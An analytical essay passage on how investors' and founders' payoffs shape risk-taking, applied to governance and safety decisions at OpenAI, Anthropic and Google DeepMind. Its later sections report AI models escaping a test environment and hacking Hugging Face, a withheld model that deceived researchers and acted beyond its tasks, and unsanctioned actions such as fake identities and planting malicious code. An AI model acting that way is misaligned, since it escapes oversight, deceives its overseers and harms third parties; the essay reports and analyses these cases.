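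Trados's ordinary shareholders held a call option with a rising strike price, much as OpenAI's charity did when its investors' cap was growing by 20 per cent a year. If Trados was worth the $60 million that SDL paid, had three more years to run and had a volatility of 50 per cent, and the interest rate was 4 per cent, then under the option formula the right to everything above the preference was worth about $19 million. The preferred holders would have owned about half the company after converting, so the ordinary shares were worth between $9 million and $19 million. But SDL may have paid extra for savings that only a merger could bring. If Trados alone was worth $30 million, the same calculation shows that the ordinary shares were worth at most $4 million.

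Laster also explained that preferred holders can rely on their contract, but when directors have a choice, they should maximise the company's value for the ordinary shareholders rather than the combined value of all the shares. In a company worth about as much as its preferences, the duty of loyalty therefore favours the ordinary shareholders, who gain most from a gamble, although it did not help them in this case.

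### Paying the founders to agree

Investors who want a sale can offer the founders part of their preference. In the example, suppose the company has an offer of 60, and carrying on would leave it worth either nothing or 100. The founders expect 20 from carrying on and the investors expect 30. The investors gain from the sale if they pay the founders less than 30, and the founders will accept anything above 20. Bargaining can therefore stop a gamble that lowers the company's expected value, though neither side has a reason to consider harm to outsiders.

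*Renegotiation of Cash Flow Rights in the Sale of VC-Backed Firms* (Broughman and Fried, 2010) covers 50 Silicon Valley companies sold in 2003 and 2004 for an average of $55 million. In 11 of the sales, investors gave up part of what their contracts entitled them to, on average $3.7 million, or about 11 per cent. The expected concession was about $1.5 million larger when investors lacked a majority on the board, and about $1.6 million larger when the company had incorporated in a state whose law favoured ordinary shareholders.

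The sample is small and depends on entrepreneurs who agreed to share their records. It leaves out listings, in which founders usually do well, and closures, in which there is little to bargain over. Broughman and Fried later reported in *Carrots & Sticks* that investors paid the founding team in 45 per cent of sales, with payments averaging 9 per cent of the price. That figure is probably higher because it includes payments to managers, like those at Trados.

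These concessions are modest, so the contracts are a fairly good guide to who gets what in a disappointing sale, when investors can insist on their contractual rights and founders have little to bargain with. OpenAI's caps, which limited gains from success, were much less reliable.

### What a headline valuation leaves out

A startup's reported, or "post-money", valuation prices every share the same as the newest ones, even though ordinary shares carry no right to get money back.

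*Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (Gornall and Strebulaev, 2017) measured the resulting error for 135 American companies with reported valuations above $1 billion, using the legal filings that set out the rights of each class of shares. Strebulaev later testified for OpenAI at the Musk trial. The paper's model resembles the option formula used earlier for OpenAI's caps. It assumes a volatility of 90 per cent and an average of four years until the company lists, is sold or fails. Gornall and Strebulaev solved for the company value at which the newest shares, with all their rights, were worth exactly what the investors had paid, then used that value to price the other shares.

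In the final version, Gornall and Strebulaev found that headline valuations were on average 48 per cent above the model's values, and that the newest shares were priced 56 per cent above the value of ordinary shares. In the model, 65 of the 135 companies were worth less than $1 billion.

The 2017 version shows how much individual terms matter, using a company that raises $100 million at a headline valuation of $1 billion:

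| Terms for the newest investors | Headline valuation above model value |
|---|---|
| Standard preference, equal to the money paid | 30% |
| The same, paid before all earlier investors | 36% |
| Preference of twice the money paid | 94% |
| Standard preference plus uncapped participation | 53% |
| Money back guaranteed in a listing | 56% |
| Standard preference, but raising $400 million | 14% |

Part of the 30 per cent gap in the first row comes from shares the company has set aside for future staff but not yet issued. Without them, the gap is 23 per cent.

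In October 2014 the payments company Square sold shares for $15.46 each, which gave it a headline valuation of $6 billion. The buyers ranked ahead of all other shareholders, and Square promised them shares worth at least $18.56 for each one they held if it went public. The model puts the company's value at $2.2 billion. Thirteen months later Square went public at $9 a share, which valued it at $2.66 billion before the new money, and had to give these investors extra shares worth $93 million.

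The model's average depends only moderately on its assumptions about volatility and more on how often companies go public, because going public usually ends the preference. The model also assumes that the newest investors paid a fair price. If a technology company pays more than the shares alone are worth, as it may when it wants a developer as a cloud customer, the ordinary shares are worth even less than the model's estimate.

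The same method gives a rough idea of what OpenAI's headline valuation meant in February 2026. Adding the $110 billion it raised to the agreed $730 billion gives $840 billion. Suppose the new stock had a standard preference and ranked first, all the other shares were ordinary, and investors expected a sale or listing after two years. With a volatility of 60 per cent and 4 per cent interest, the company's value then depends on whether the new stock has to convert:

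| Chance that a listing forces conversion | Value of the whole company | Value of the shares that existed before the round |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | $840 billion | $730 billion |
| Even | About $700 billion | About $590 billion |
| None | About $470 billion | About $360 billion |

The first case is probably closest to the truth, since OpenAI plans to list in 2027 and few buyers could afford the whole company. Even so, the staff and the charity hold ordinary shares, so on these assumptions their stakes are worth at most what the headline price implies.

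A company's headline valuation can also rise while its value falls. Gornall and Strebulaev calculate that when SpaceX raised money in August 2008, after several failed launches, its headline valuation rose by 36 per cent and its value fell by 67 per cent. The new investors agreed to the higher price because SpaceX promised that if the company was sold, they would get twice their money back before anyone else was paid. Among the 44 companies in the sample that had gone public, been sold or failed, those with the most overstated valuations tended to do worst.

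To avoid reporting a lower valuation, a struggling AI developer could offer new investors a larger liquidation preference. The company would then have to sell for more before ordinary shares paid out, so the founders and staff would have more reason to gamble just as the company became weaker.

### Contract terms and what companies achieve

It is hard to test whether investor protections change how startups behave, because strong investors can demand better terms and also tend to find better companies. A simple comparison might credit the terms with success that came from pairing strong investors with better companies. In *Venture capital contracts*, Ewens, Gorbenko and Korteweg (2022) addressed this by modelling how investors and entrepreneurs search for each other and bargain, and fitting the model to a large set of first financing rounds. They found that one division of the shares gives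 a startup the best chance of success, but that investors use their bargaining power to get terms that favor them more than that division would.

In a draft of their study, Ewens, Gorbenko and Korteweg (2018) report that participation rights and board seats for investors usually lowered the company's value while giving investors a larger share of it. Terms that penalise investors who do not join later rounds had the opposite effect. The results depend on how well the model describes the way founders and investors search for each other. They also cover value and success rather than the choice of projects, and a company may lose value because its founders work less hard or because it chooses different projects.

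*Venture Capital Contract Design and Innovation* (Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring which projects startups choose. It covers 741 early financing contracts signed between 2002 and 2016. Startups whose investors had participation rights or a full ratchet produced fewer patents, and other inventors cited their patents less. If an investor paid $10 a share and the company later sells shares at $5, a full ratchet lets each of the investor's shares convert into two ordinary ones. The drop in patenting was small in the first year, largest in the second and smaller again in the third.

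Founders bear most of the cost of a ratchet, so they have reason to avoid long research projects that might force them to raise money at a lower price. Participation rights, as in the earlier example, give investors a reason to sell early. Both incentives would reduce research. But investors may also insist on strong protection when they doubt a company's technology, and patent counts measure useful inventions rather than risks taken. For an AI developer, the same terms could discourage safety research as easily as capabilities research, since either may take years to produce results.

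### Funds that borrowed from the government

A venture capital fund's choices depend on what it owes its own investors. Denes (2017), in *When Do Firms Risk Shift*, studied funds that borrowed from a US government programme for small businesses. They typically borrowed about two dollars for each dollar of their own. They paid little more than the interest rate on government bonds, even if they got into trouble, and the loans put few restrictions on their investments.

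The programme moves a fund to a special office when its capital falls below a threshold or it breaks the rules. The fund can still keep investing, and on average does so for seven years. Denes compared how funds invested before and after the move with how healthy funds invested over the same period, using 500 funds and 22,789 rounds of financing. After the move, the companies that funds backed were about 26 per cent more likely than average to be a high credit risk and had about 25 per cent fewer patents. The funds also bought shares more often instead of lending, and they mostly put the money into riskier companies they already owned. They showed no such shift in the two years before the move.

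Companies with weak credit and few patents may be worse rather than riskier, and a troubled fund may have no better choices. But Denes also compared government-backed funds with private funds run by the same venture firms, and only the government-backed ones took more risk in distress. The shares of publicly traded funds rose by 2.4 to 4.3 per cent around the dates of these investments, while the government's losses grew. Jensen and Meckling predicted this pattern.

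The oil producers Gilje studied took less risk as they neared bankruptcy, but their lenders could restrict them or charge them more, whereas the government did neither to these funds.

### A fund that can afford many failures

Investors who are cautious about one company may still want the companies they back to take large risks. A fund holds many companies, so it can accept that most will fail if a few succeed on a huge scale. According to research cited by Laster, venture investors typically seek ten times their money within five years.

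Suppose a fund puts 20 into each of 25 companies, or 500 in all. Each company can follow a safe plan that returns 1.5 times the money, or make a bet with a one-in-ten chance of returning 20 times the money. If all the companies bet, the fund gets back 1,000 on average instead of 750, and it loses money about 27 per cent of the time. A founder who makes the same bet has a 90 per cent chance of ending up with nothing.

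In *Risk-Seeking Governance*, Broughman and Wansley (2023) use this difference to explain why venture investors have become less strict with founders. Founders cannot spread their risk, so they would otherwise be more careful than the fund wants. In return for bolder choices, investors give them more shares and control and promise not to replace them. Broughman and Wansley connect this bargain to startups that defied regulators and lost billions of dollars.

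The argument fits the Trados case better than it may seem, because Sequoia's partner wanted to move his money and time out of a moderately successful company and into something with a chance of an enormous return. The liquidation preference made the sale attractive, and the fund's other opportunities made it urgent.

A fund's patience also affects the companies it backs. In *Tolerance for Failure and Corporate Innovation* (2010, final version 2014), Tian and Wang measured investors' tolerance by how long venture firms had kept financing companies they eventually wrote off. Among companies that later went public, those with more tolerant backers had more patents, and more influential ones. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Advantage of Tolerating Failure*, the effect was much stronger when the investor had come in early, and it lasted for years after the listing, when most venture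 investors had sold their shares. Tian and Wang argue that the result is not simply due to tolerant investors choosing more inventive companies.

Tian and Wang's measure doesn't distinguish patience from stubbornness. The distressed funds that Denes studied also kept putting money into companies they already owned, but they were gambling with the government's money. Tian and Wang's sample also leaves out the patiently financed companies that never went public.

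Investors may influence risk more by choosing which companies to fund than by supervising them. Campello and Junqueira found that tax policy shifted venture capital towards riskier and more experimental companies. They found no sign in board votes, executive turnover or the prices at which investors sold that investors had changed how they ran the companies.

Spreading money across companies does not reduce the harm to outsiders. If each of the fund's 25 companies has a 1 per cent chance of causing a serious accident, the chance of at least one accident is about 22 per cent. The fund would probably lose only a twenty-fifth of its money in each accident, while the people harmed could lose everything. However, if one AI accident brought strict rules or a collapse in prices for the whole industry, a fund that owned several AI developers would have some reason to care how careful each was.

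### When one company takes much of the money

The portfolio argument weakens when a fund puts much of its money into one company. Suppose the same fund invests 250 of its 500 in a single AI developer, and its other investments return the 250 they cost. If the developer follows the safe plan, the fund gets back 625. If the developer bets, the fund gets 5,250 one time in ten and 250 otherwise, an average of 750. The bet is still better on average, but the fund now loses half its money nine times out of ten.

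How the fund's managers react depends on how they are paid and on whether they need to raise another fund. Managers commonly keep about a fifth of the profits and do not share the losses. On those terms they expect 95 from the bet and 25 from the safe plan, so their pay works like a call option and favours the bet. But a manager who has lost half of a fund will struggle to raise the next one. Tian and Wang found that a shortage of capital and worries about their careers made venture firms less tolerant of failure, and that less experienced firms were more exposed to these pressures. Their evidence suggests that concentrating a fund's money would make many managers more cautious, but they did not study funds with half their money in one company.

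OpenAI's early history points weakly in the same direction. Vinod Khosla apologised to his backers for the size of his firm's stake, but he still invested, at a price that would repay the risk many times over if OpenAI succeeded.

Investments in the leading AI developers have since outgrown most venture funds. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank supplied all of OpenAI's February 2026 round, and SoftBank had by then committed up to $60 billion to the company. Amazon and Nvidia also sell computing equipment or services and have strategic aims of their own. Funds with small stakes in many companies are the investors most likely to accept frequent failure, but they usually have little say over a large developer. An investor with tens of billions of dollars in one developer has more influence and much more to lose from a failed bet, unless its preference is large enough to return its money.

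## How AI developers with different claims have behaved

Venture investors and founders often want different things from the same company because they hold different claims on it. If claims influence the largest AI developers in the same way, developers with different owners should treat safety differently. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind allow a rough comparison. OpenAI capped its investors' returns until October 2025, when it gave them ordinary shares. Anthropic has never capped its investors' returns. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, so its owners also own a search, advertising and cloud business.

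| Developer | Who gains from a very large success | Who chooses the directors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 to October 2025 | Investors and staff up to their caps, then the charity | The charity |
| OpenAI since October 2025 | All shareholders, including the charity | The charity |
| Anthropic | All holders of its two ordinary classes of share | A trust chooses four of seven, the founders in effect three |
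| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders | Alphabet's shareholders, with its two founders holding about half the votes |

If the earlier models are right, the October 2025 exchange made OpenAI more willing to take risks if investors and managers control its decisions, and less willing if the charity does. Anthropic's investors have nearly the same payoff as OpenAI's investors now do, so a lasting difference in risk-taking between the two companies would have to come from who chooses the directors or from something other than payoffs.

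Alphabet's owners have another reason for care, because Google sells Gemini itself and has the assets to pay damages. In the earlier example of a company choosing between a capability bet and a safety programme, a failure caused 400 of harm to outsiders (amounts in this section's examples are in millions of dollars). An owner with no other assets valued the bet at 300 and the programme at 275.5, and so preferred the bet. An owner who had to pay for all the harm would value them at 100 and 255.5, and would prefer the programme. This reasoning assumes that a court would make Google pay, which has not been tested in a large AI accident.

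### Anthropic's trust has votes and no money

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds special stock that "has no economic rights" but lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors. Anthropic has also stated that new trustees have no financial stake in the company.

Anthropic's trust is therefore in the position OpenAI's charity would be in if it sold all its shares. In the three-project example, OpenAI's charity gives up 6.4 by choosing the safety programme over the bet, while such a trust gives up nothing.

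The trust's power is narrower than the charity's. Anthropic states in its filing that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). The trustees can choose directors and give advice. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the founders designed the trust to elect a gradually increasing number of directors. Zinner dates the trust's separate right to elect four directors to February 2026, so most of Anthropic's record predates it.

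In practice, directors chosen by Anthropic's trust did not always hold a majority on the board. In early October 2026, one of the trust's four seats was empty, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, had the tie-breaking vote. The trust's governing agreement was not public then.

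The trustees also have to judge technical risks. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the trustees as the head of a global health organisation, the head of a security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi and estimated what OpenAI's charity lost in its conversion, calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Weiss raised the same problem of competence about directors without a financial conflict.

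The seven co-founders have the most influence over everything else, because their company holds the special share with 50.1 per cent of the general vote. That share also carries no economic rights, but each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the listing price of $83, and has pledged to give away 80 per cent of that equity. The pledge reduces the personal fortune at stake but puts no kink in the payoff, so it does not by itself make a founder prefer a narrower range of outcomes. It mainly weakens money as a motive relative to the founder's other concerns. A founder who values what the donations will achieve still has a reason to want a very large success.

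Mowshowitz also points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Both groups own shares, so if enough of them agree, people with an uncapped financial interest can overrule the one body that has none. There is no sign that they have tried.

Anthropic has also created a claim closer to OpenAI's old residual. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), it commits 5 per cent of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund, with a further 2 per cent, at the board's discretion, for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a baseline. If the company's value rose by half from the baseline and the board granted the full amount, the fund would own 7 per cent of the company and its holding would be worth 2.1 times as much as before. The fund's payoff is therefore convex, like that of OpenAI's charity under the caps. But the fund has no vote on general matters and Anthropic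 owns it outright, so it can affect risk-taking only through directors who want it to grow.

### Profits that a cap does not reach

A cap on the return from shares does not limit an investor's other profits. Weiss argues that this matters a great deal for AI startups, because deals involving corporate investors supplied 89.7 per cent of the money invested in generative AI startups worldwide in 2023. He cites Strebulaev and Wang's survey of 79 corporate venture capital units, which invest on behalf of large companies. Only 11 per cent of the units put financial aims ahead of strategic ones, such as early access to a startup's technology.

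An investor that also sells computing power to the company can push for speed even though its claim is capped. In the three-project example, investors with a cap of 100 expected 95 from the safety programme and 50 from the capability bet. Suppose one investor holds all the capped claims, and the bet requires the company to buy computing power from that investor, who earns a 30 per cent profit on the sale. If the order exceeds 150, the profit exceeds 45, which brings the investor's expected return from the bet above 95, so the investor prefers the bet. The investor keeps the profit even if the bet fails, provided the company has paid its bill.

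Corporate investors may also recover something when a startup fails. In 2024 Amazon, Google and Microsoft reportedly hired staff from the AI startups Adept, Character.AI and Inflection and licensed their technology instead of buying the companies. The startups used the licence fees to pay back their investors. An investor that can hire the staff and license the technology after a failure has less to lose from one, whether or not its shares are capped.

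Weiss finds a similar channel for managers. OpenAI reportedly did business, or discussed doing so, with companies in which Sam Altman held an interest, including the fusion startup Helion and the forum site Reddit. Altman had no direct share in OpenAI's profits, so a cap on them could not have limited whatever he stood to gain from such deals, even if the terms were fair.

Several of Anthropic's suppliers now own shares in it. Seven companies bought $26 billion of its shares privately alongside the public sale, and five of them already sold it chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. None of these shares carries a general vote. The chipmaker AMD had earlier promised to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and used its chips. It paid half of that at the listing, and any further payment depends on Anthropic using more of its chips. In all, Anthropic has committed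 to spending about $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026.

Zinner cautions that a supplier's contractual rights are not evidence that it has used them to press Anthropic. Anthropic also depends less on any one backer than a typical startup does, since it raised about $117 billion from the listing. A supplier's threat to withhold money therefore has little force, though a threat to withhold chips might have more.

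One objection to Weiss is that investors cared enough about the limit on their returns to want it removed. Those who invested in OpenAI in October 2024 had secured the right to a refund if it did not restructure. Weiss concedes in a footnote that if investor pressure drove the restructuring, this suggests the caps were low enough to matter. The survey also does not show that corporate investors ignore money, since an investor can rank strategy first and still want a large return. Amazon holds 14.6 per cent of Anthropic, a stake worth around $200 billion at the listing price, and presumably cares what happens to it.

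The reply is convincing about what investors want but less useful on conduct, because the investors constrained by the cap tried to remove it instead of asking OpenAI for a safer plan. Caps also constrain funds most when they have nothing to sell to the company, and such funds tend to have less influence over a developer than the firms that supply its computing power.

### The charity tries to remove a chief executive

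When the board of OpenAI's charity dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, no shareholder had the power to reverse the decision, but the board reversed it within five days. This is the only public case of the charity using its control against management, so it is the best test of whether formal control has any effect when everyone with money at stake objects.

Testimony at the 2026 trial described how the board reached its decision. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted for the dismissal, testified that it began when Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a fellow director, brought her serious concerns about Altman. She described a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour rather than any single act (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever said he had been thinking about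 the problem for about a year. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, supported part of this account. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports her testimony that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite.

Toner also testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter, and that she was not surprised because she was used to the board knowing little. Such a board can hardly weigh a bet on capabilities against spending on safety, since it may not hear of the choice until the company has made it. OpenAI's payoffs and charter gave the directors a duty to act, but the directors got their information from the managers they were supposed to control.

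The staff's threat to follow Altman to Microsoft defeated the board. OpenAI's value was then far below the level at which the caps would limit payouts, so staff and investors stood to lose almost as much from a collapse as ordinary shareholders would have, and the caps gave neither group a reason to side with the charity.

In Weiss's example, an investor threatens to cut off funding, and a board devoted to the public good gives in because the company would otherwise close. OpenAI's directors faced a worse alternative. Had they held out, much the same people would probably have built much the same systems inside Microsoft, which has ordinary shareholders and no charity above it. Suppose releasing a careless product does society 5 units of harm, and the same product from Microsoft would do 10. A board whose only alternative was closure would refuse the release, but one that expected its staff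 to leave and release the product at Microsoft would allow it. Giving way therefore does not prove that the directors cared about money or had stopped caring about the mission.

At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo pressed Altman on his conditions for returning. According to California Insider, these included removing the original board and vetting a new one with the approval of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Musk alleged that Microsoft had helped engineer Altman's return to seize the board. Altman answered that he went back at the board's invitation because he "cared about the mission and the people". Nadella testified that Musk had never contacted him to complain that Microsoft's investments broke any special terms, Quartz (2026) reports. The judge dismissed the case without deciding how much influence Microsoft had used.

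The episode shows that the charity could dismiss the chief executive but could not keep him out, and that the people who overruled it had no formal power to do so. It is weak evidence about safety because, by Toner's account, the dispute was over candour, not a particular model. The board had also done little to explain itself or to prepare staff and investors for the news. A board with a clear safety finding to publish might have kept the support of more staff.

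Since 2023, a committee of the charity's board has gained the power to halt a model's release without dismissing anybody. A halt is a much smaller step than a dismissal and easier to sustain. But the staff now own uncapped shares in a company worth many times more than it was then, and other developers would hire them at once. If a halt put enough of that wealth at risk, their threat to leave would be at least as strong as it was in 2023.

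### Computing power and written promises

OpenAI made the clearest promise of resources while its investors' returns were still capped. In July 2023 it set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people, and pledged the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. Sutskever and the team's other leader, Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power. Fortune reported that month that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for it, although they came nowhere near 20 per cent. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind had made a comparable public promise, so no one can tell whether they would have kept one.

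The missing computing power fits the models' prediction that managers far below their caps behave like ordinary owners and prefer to spend on the next AI model. It would also be expected at any company short of chips. The charity's directors did not prevent it, although their mission formally came first.

Published safety rules have moved in the same direction at all three developers. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, ruled out releasing a model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards. The April 2025 revision replaced that limit with a judgement about whether the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that one company's safeguards would lose much of their value to society if others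 did not adopt them.

In 2023 Anthropic had gone further than either, promising to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Time magazine reported that it withdrew the promise to pause alone in February 2026. Mowshowitz finds the same position in the listing documents, which describe slowing development as something for the whole industry to do. He also reads Anthropic as telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses its AI to speed up its AI research.

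A developer with capped investors, one with uncapped investors and one owned by a large company have all made part of their restraint conditional on what competitors do. OpenAI did so while its investors' returns were still capped. This pattern is hard to explain by how investors' or owners' payoffs are structured, but race models explain it easily, because in them a firm that slows down alone loses the prize.

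### Models delayed or withheld

OpenAI's caution about releases varied while its investors' returns were capped. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about six months on safety work before releasing it in March 2023. By April 2025, according to the Financial Times, it was giving some testers only days to examine new models. The caps were still in place then, although investors had been promised either their removal or a refund.

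OpenAI showed more restraint after the caps on investor payoffs ended. When its agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, OpenAI paused much of its model development for two weeks, according to Seetharaman. On 7 August 2026 it slowed the release of its next model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI told Axios that it "cannot rule out" that the model had critical hacking abilities (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It also halted internal work that did not meet stricter security rules.

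The delay was short, and OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days later. Its president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap" in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Astra was the first model OpenAI had planned to release after finding that it met the "critical" threshold for hacking, which Fortune (2026) explains as the ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws. OpenAI says it had added stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, monitoring of all the model's actions and reasoning, and an alignment test that a model must pass before staff can use it internally.

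Three weeks later, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company had planned to launch it in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that in internal tests the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks.

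OpenAI's decision to withhold the model is the strongest evidence against a simple link between caps and caution. The company expected the model to be a major improvement and was trying to raise $30 billion from new investors that month, and all its owners held uncapped shares or something close to them. While investor returns were capped, OpenAI had not publicly abandoned a flagship model for failing its safety tests.

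But the decision probably cost little, and an ordinary profit-seeking owner might well have done the same. Customers could already buy GPT-6 Astra, which was less than four weeks old. A model that disobeys instructions and uses applications without permission is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, and another incident like the Hugging Face attack could have cost the shareholders far more than a postponed launch. It is also not public whether the charity's safety committee took part in the decision.

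Astra is the more telling case because safety and sales conflicted. Its hacking skill threatened outsiders but was not a defect for customers. OpenAI delayed the model, added safeguards and released it within a month. That could be a sensible balance or a hurried one, and the dates alone are not enough to tell which.

In its best-known delay, Anthropic held back a version of Claude that it had finished in the summer of 2022, partly for fear of starting a race. It released Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT had started one. Anthropic's investors had uncapped returns and the trust did not yet elect any directors, so the founders' own views most likely explain the delay. Waiting lost the company its lead in a market that turned out to be very large.

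Google DeepMind has been criticized for publishing safety information late. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish the accompanying safety document until about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a commitment on openness that it had signed in Seoul in 2024. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. Alphabet has a lot of money and many other businesses to lose, which should make it careful about disasters but gives it little reason to publish test results promptly.

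### How outsiders rate them

Outside assessments rate Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind more similarly than their ownership would suggest. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies on safety. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. In December 2025 Anthropic kept its C+, OpenAI rose to a C+ and Google DeepMind rose to a C. OpenAI's improvement came too soon after the October conversion to have resulted from it, and the grades depend heavily on what companies choose to publish.

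The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during tests of their hacking ability, including attempts to create fake online identities and to slip malicious code into an open-source project. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic is the company whose controller has no money at stake, yet its model took more of these actions. The count also depends on how capable each model is and how often the institute tested it, so it is weak evidence of how much care either company took.

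### Other explanations for the same conduct

Growth in its models' capabilities could explain most of what changed at OpenAI. Before 2026 it had no model that could find and exploit unknown security flaws on its own, so it never had to decide whether to delay one for that reason. A company whose appetite for risk stayed the same would withhold more models as they became more dangerous. Comparing OpenAI's releases before and after October 2025 therefore means comparing different kinds of decisions.

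Delaware and California also attached their safety conditions to the exchange that removed the caps, so the two changes came at the same time. If OpenAI has been more careful since, the conditions explain it at least as well as the charity's flatter payoff does. The conditions could equally have hidden an increase in the investors' appetite for risk.

Musk's lawsuit may have encouraged OpenAI to behave well for a time. He was asking the court to undo the conversion and remove Altman and Brockman, and a serious accident would have helped his case. But the judge dismissed his claims in May 2026, four months before OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so this threat had faded by then.

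Every developer in the comparison faces competition. This probably explains why their safety rules became conditional on what rivals do, and it may make the developers behave more alike than their owners' interests alone would. Some investors also have stakes in more than one developer. Google owns 13.4 per cent of Anthropic, while Amazon and Microsoft own parts of both Anthropic and OpenAI. In the race models, developers take fewer risks when they care less about who wins, and a company that owns part of its rival should care somewhat less. No one has measured whether Google's stake in Anthropic has slowed Google DeepMind down.

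Leaders' beliefs are the hardest factor to separate from payoffs, because the leaders chose the payoffs. Anthropic's founders wanted a cautious company, so they designed the trust and pledged most of their equity. If Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, the cause may be its founders' views rather than its structure. The same applies to OpenAI, where Altman and his colleagues chose the caps in 2019 and the company chose to remove them in 2025, when it needed more money.

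Three developers and one change in investors' claims are too few to estimate the effect of payoffs the way Balla and colleagues did for thrifts. Caps did not ensure restraint, since OpenAI had them when it left its safety team short of computing power and loosened its rules. Removing them did not end restraint either, since OpenAI has since paused development and abandoned a model. Caps could still have moderately increased or reduced risk-taking.

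The public record is also uneven, because cancelled launches make headlines while decisions to give next year's chips to a larger training run instead of safety research usually stay inside the company. Most of the decisions that the models describe are of the second kind. To see whether investors' claims affect these decisions, outsiders would need each developer to report how much computing power its safety teams requested and received each year.
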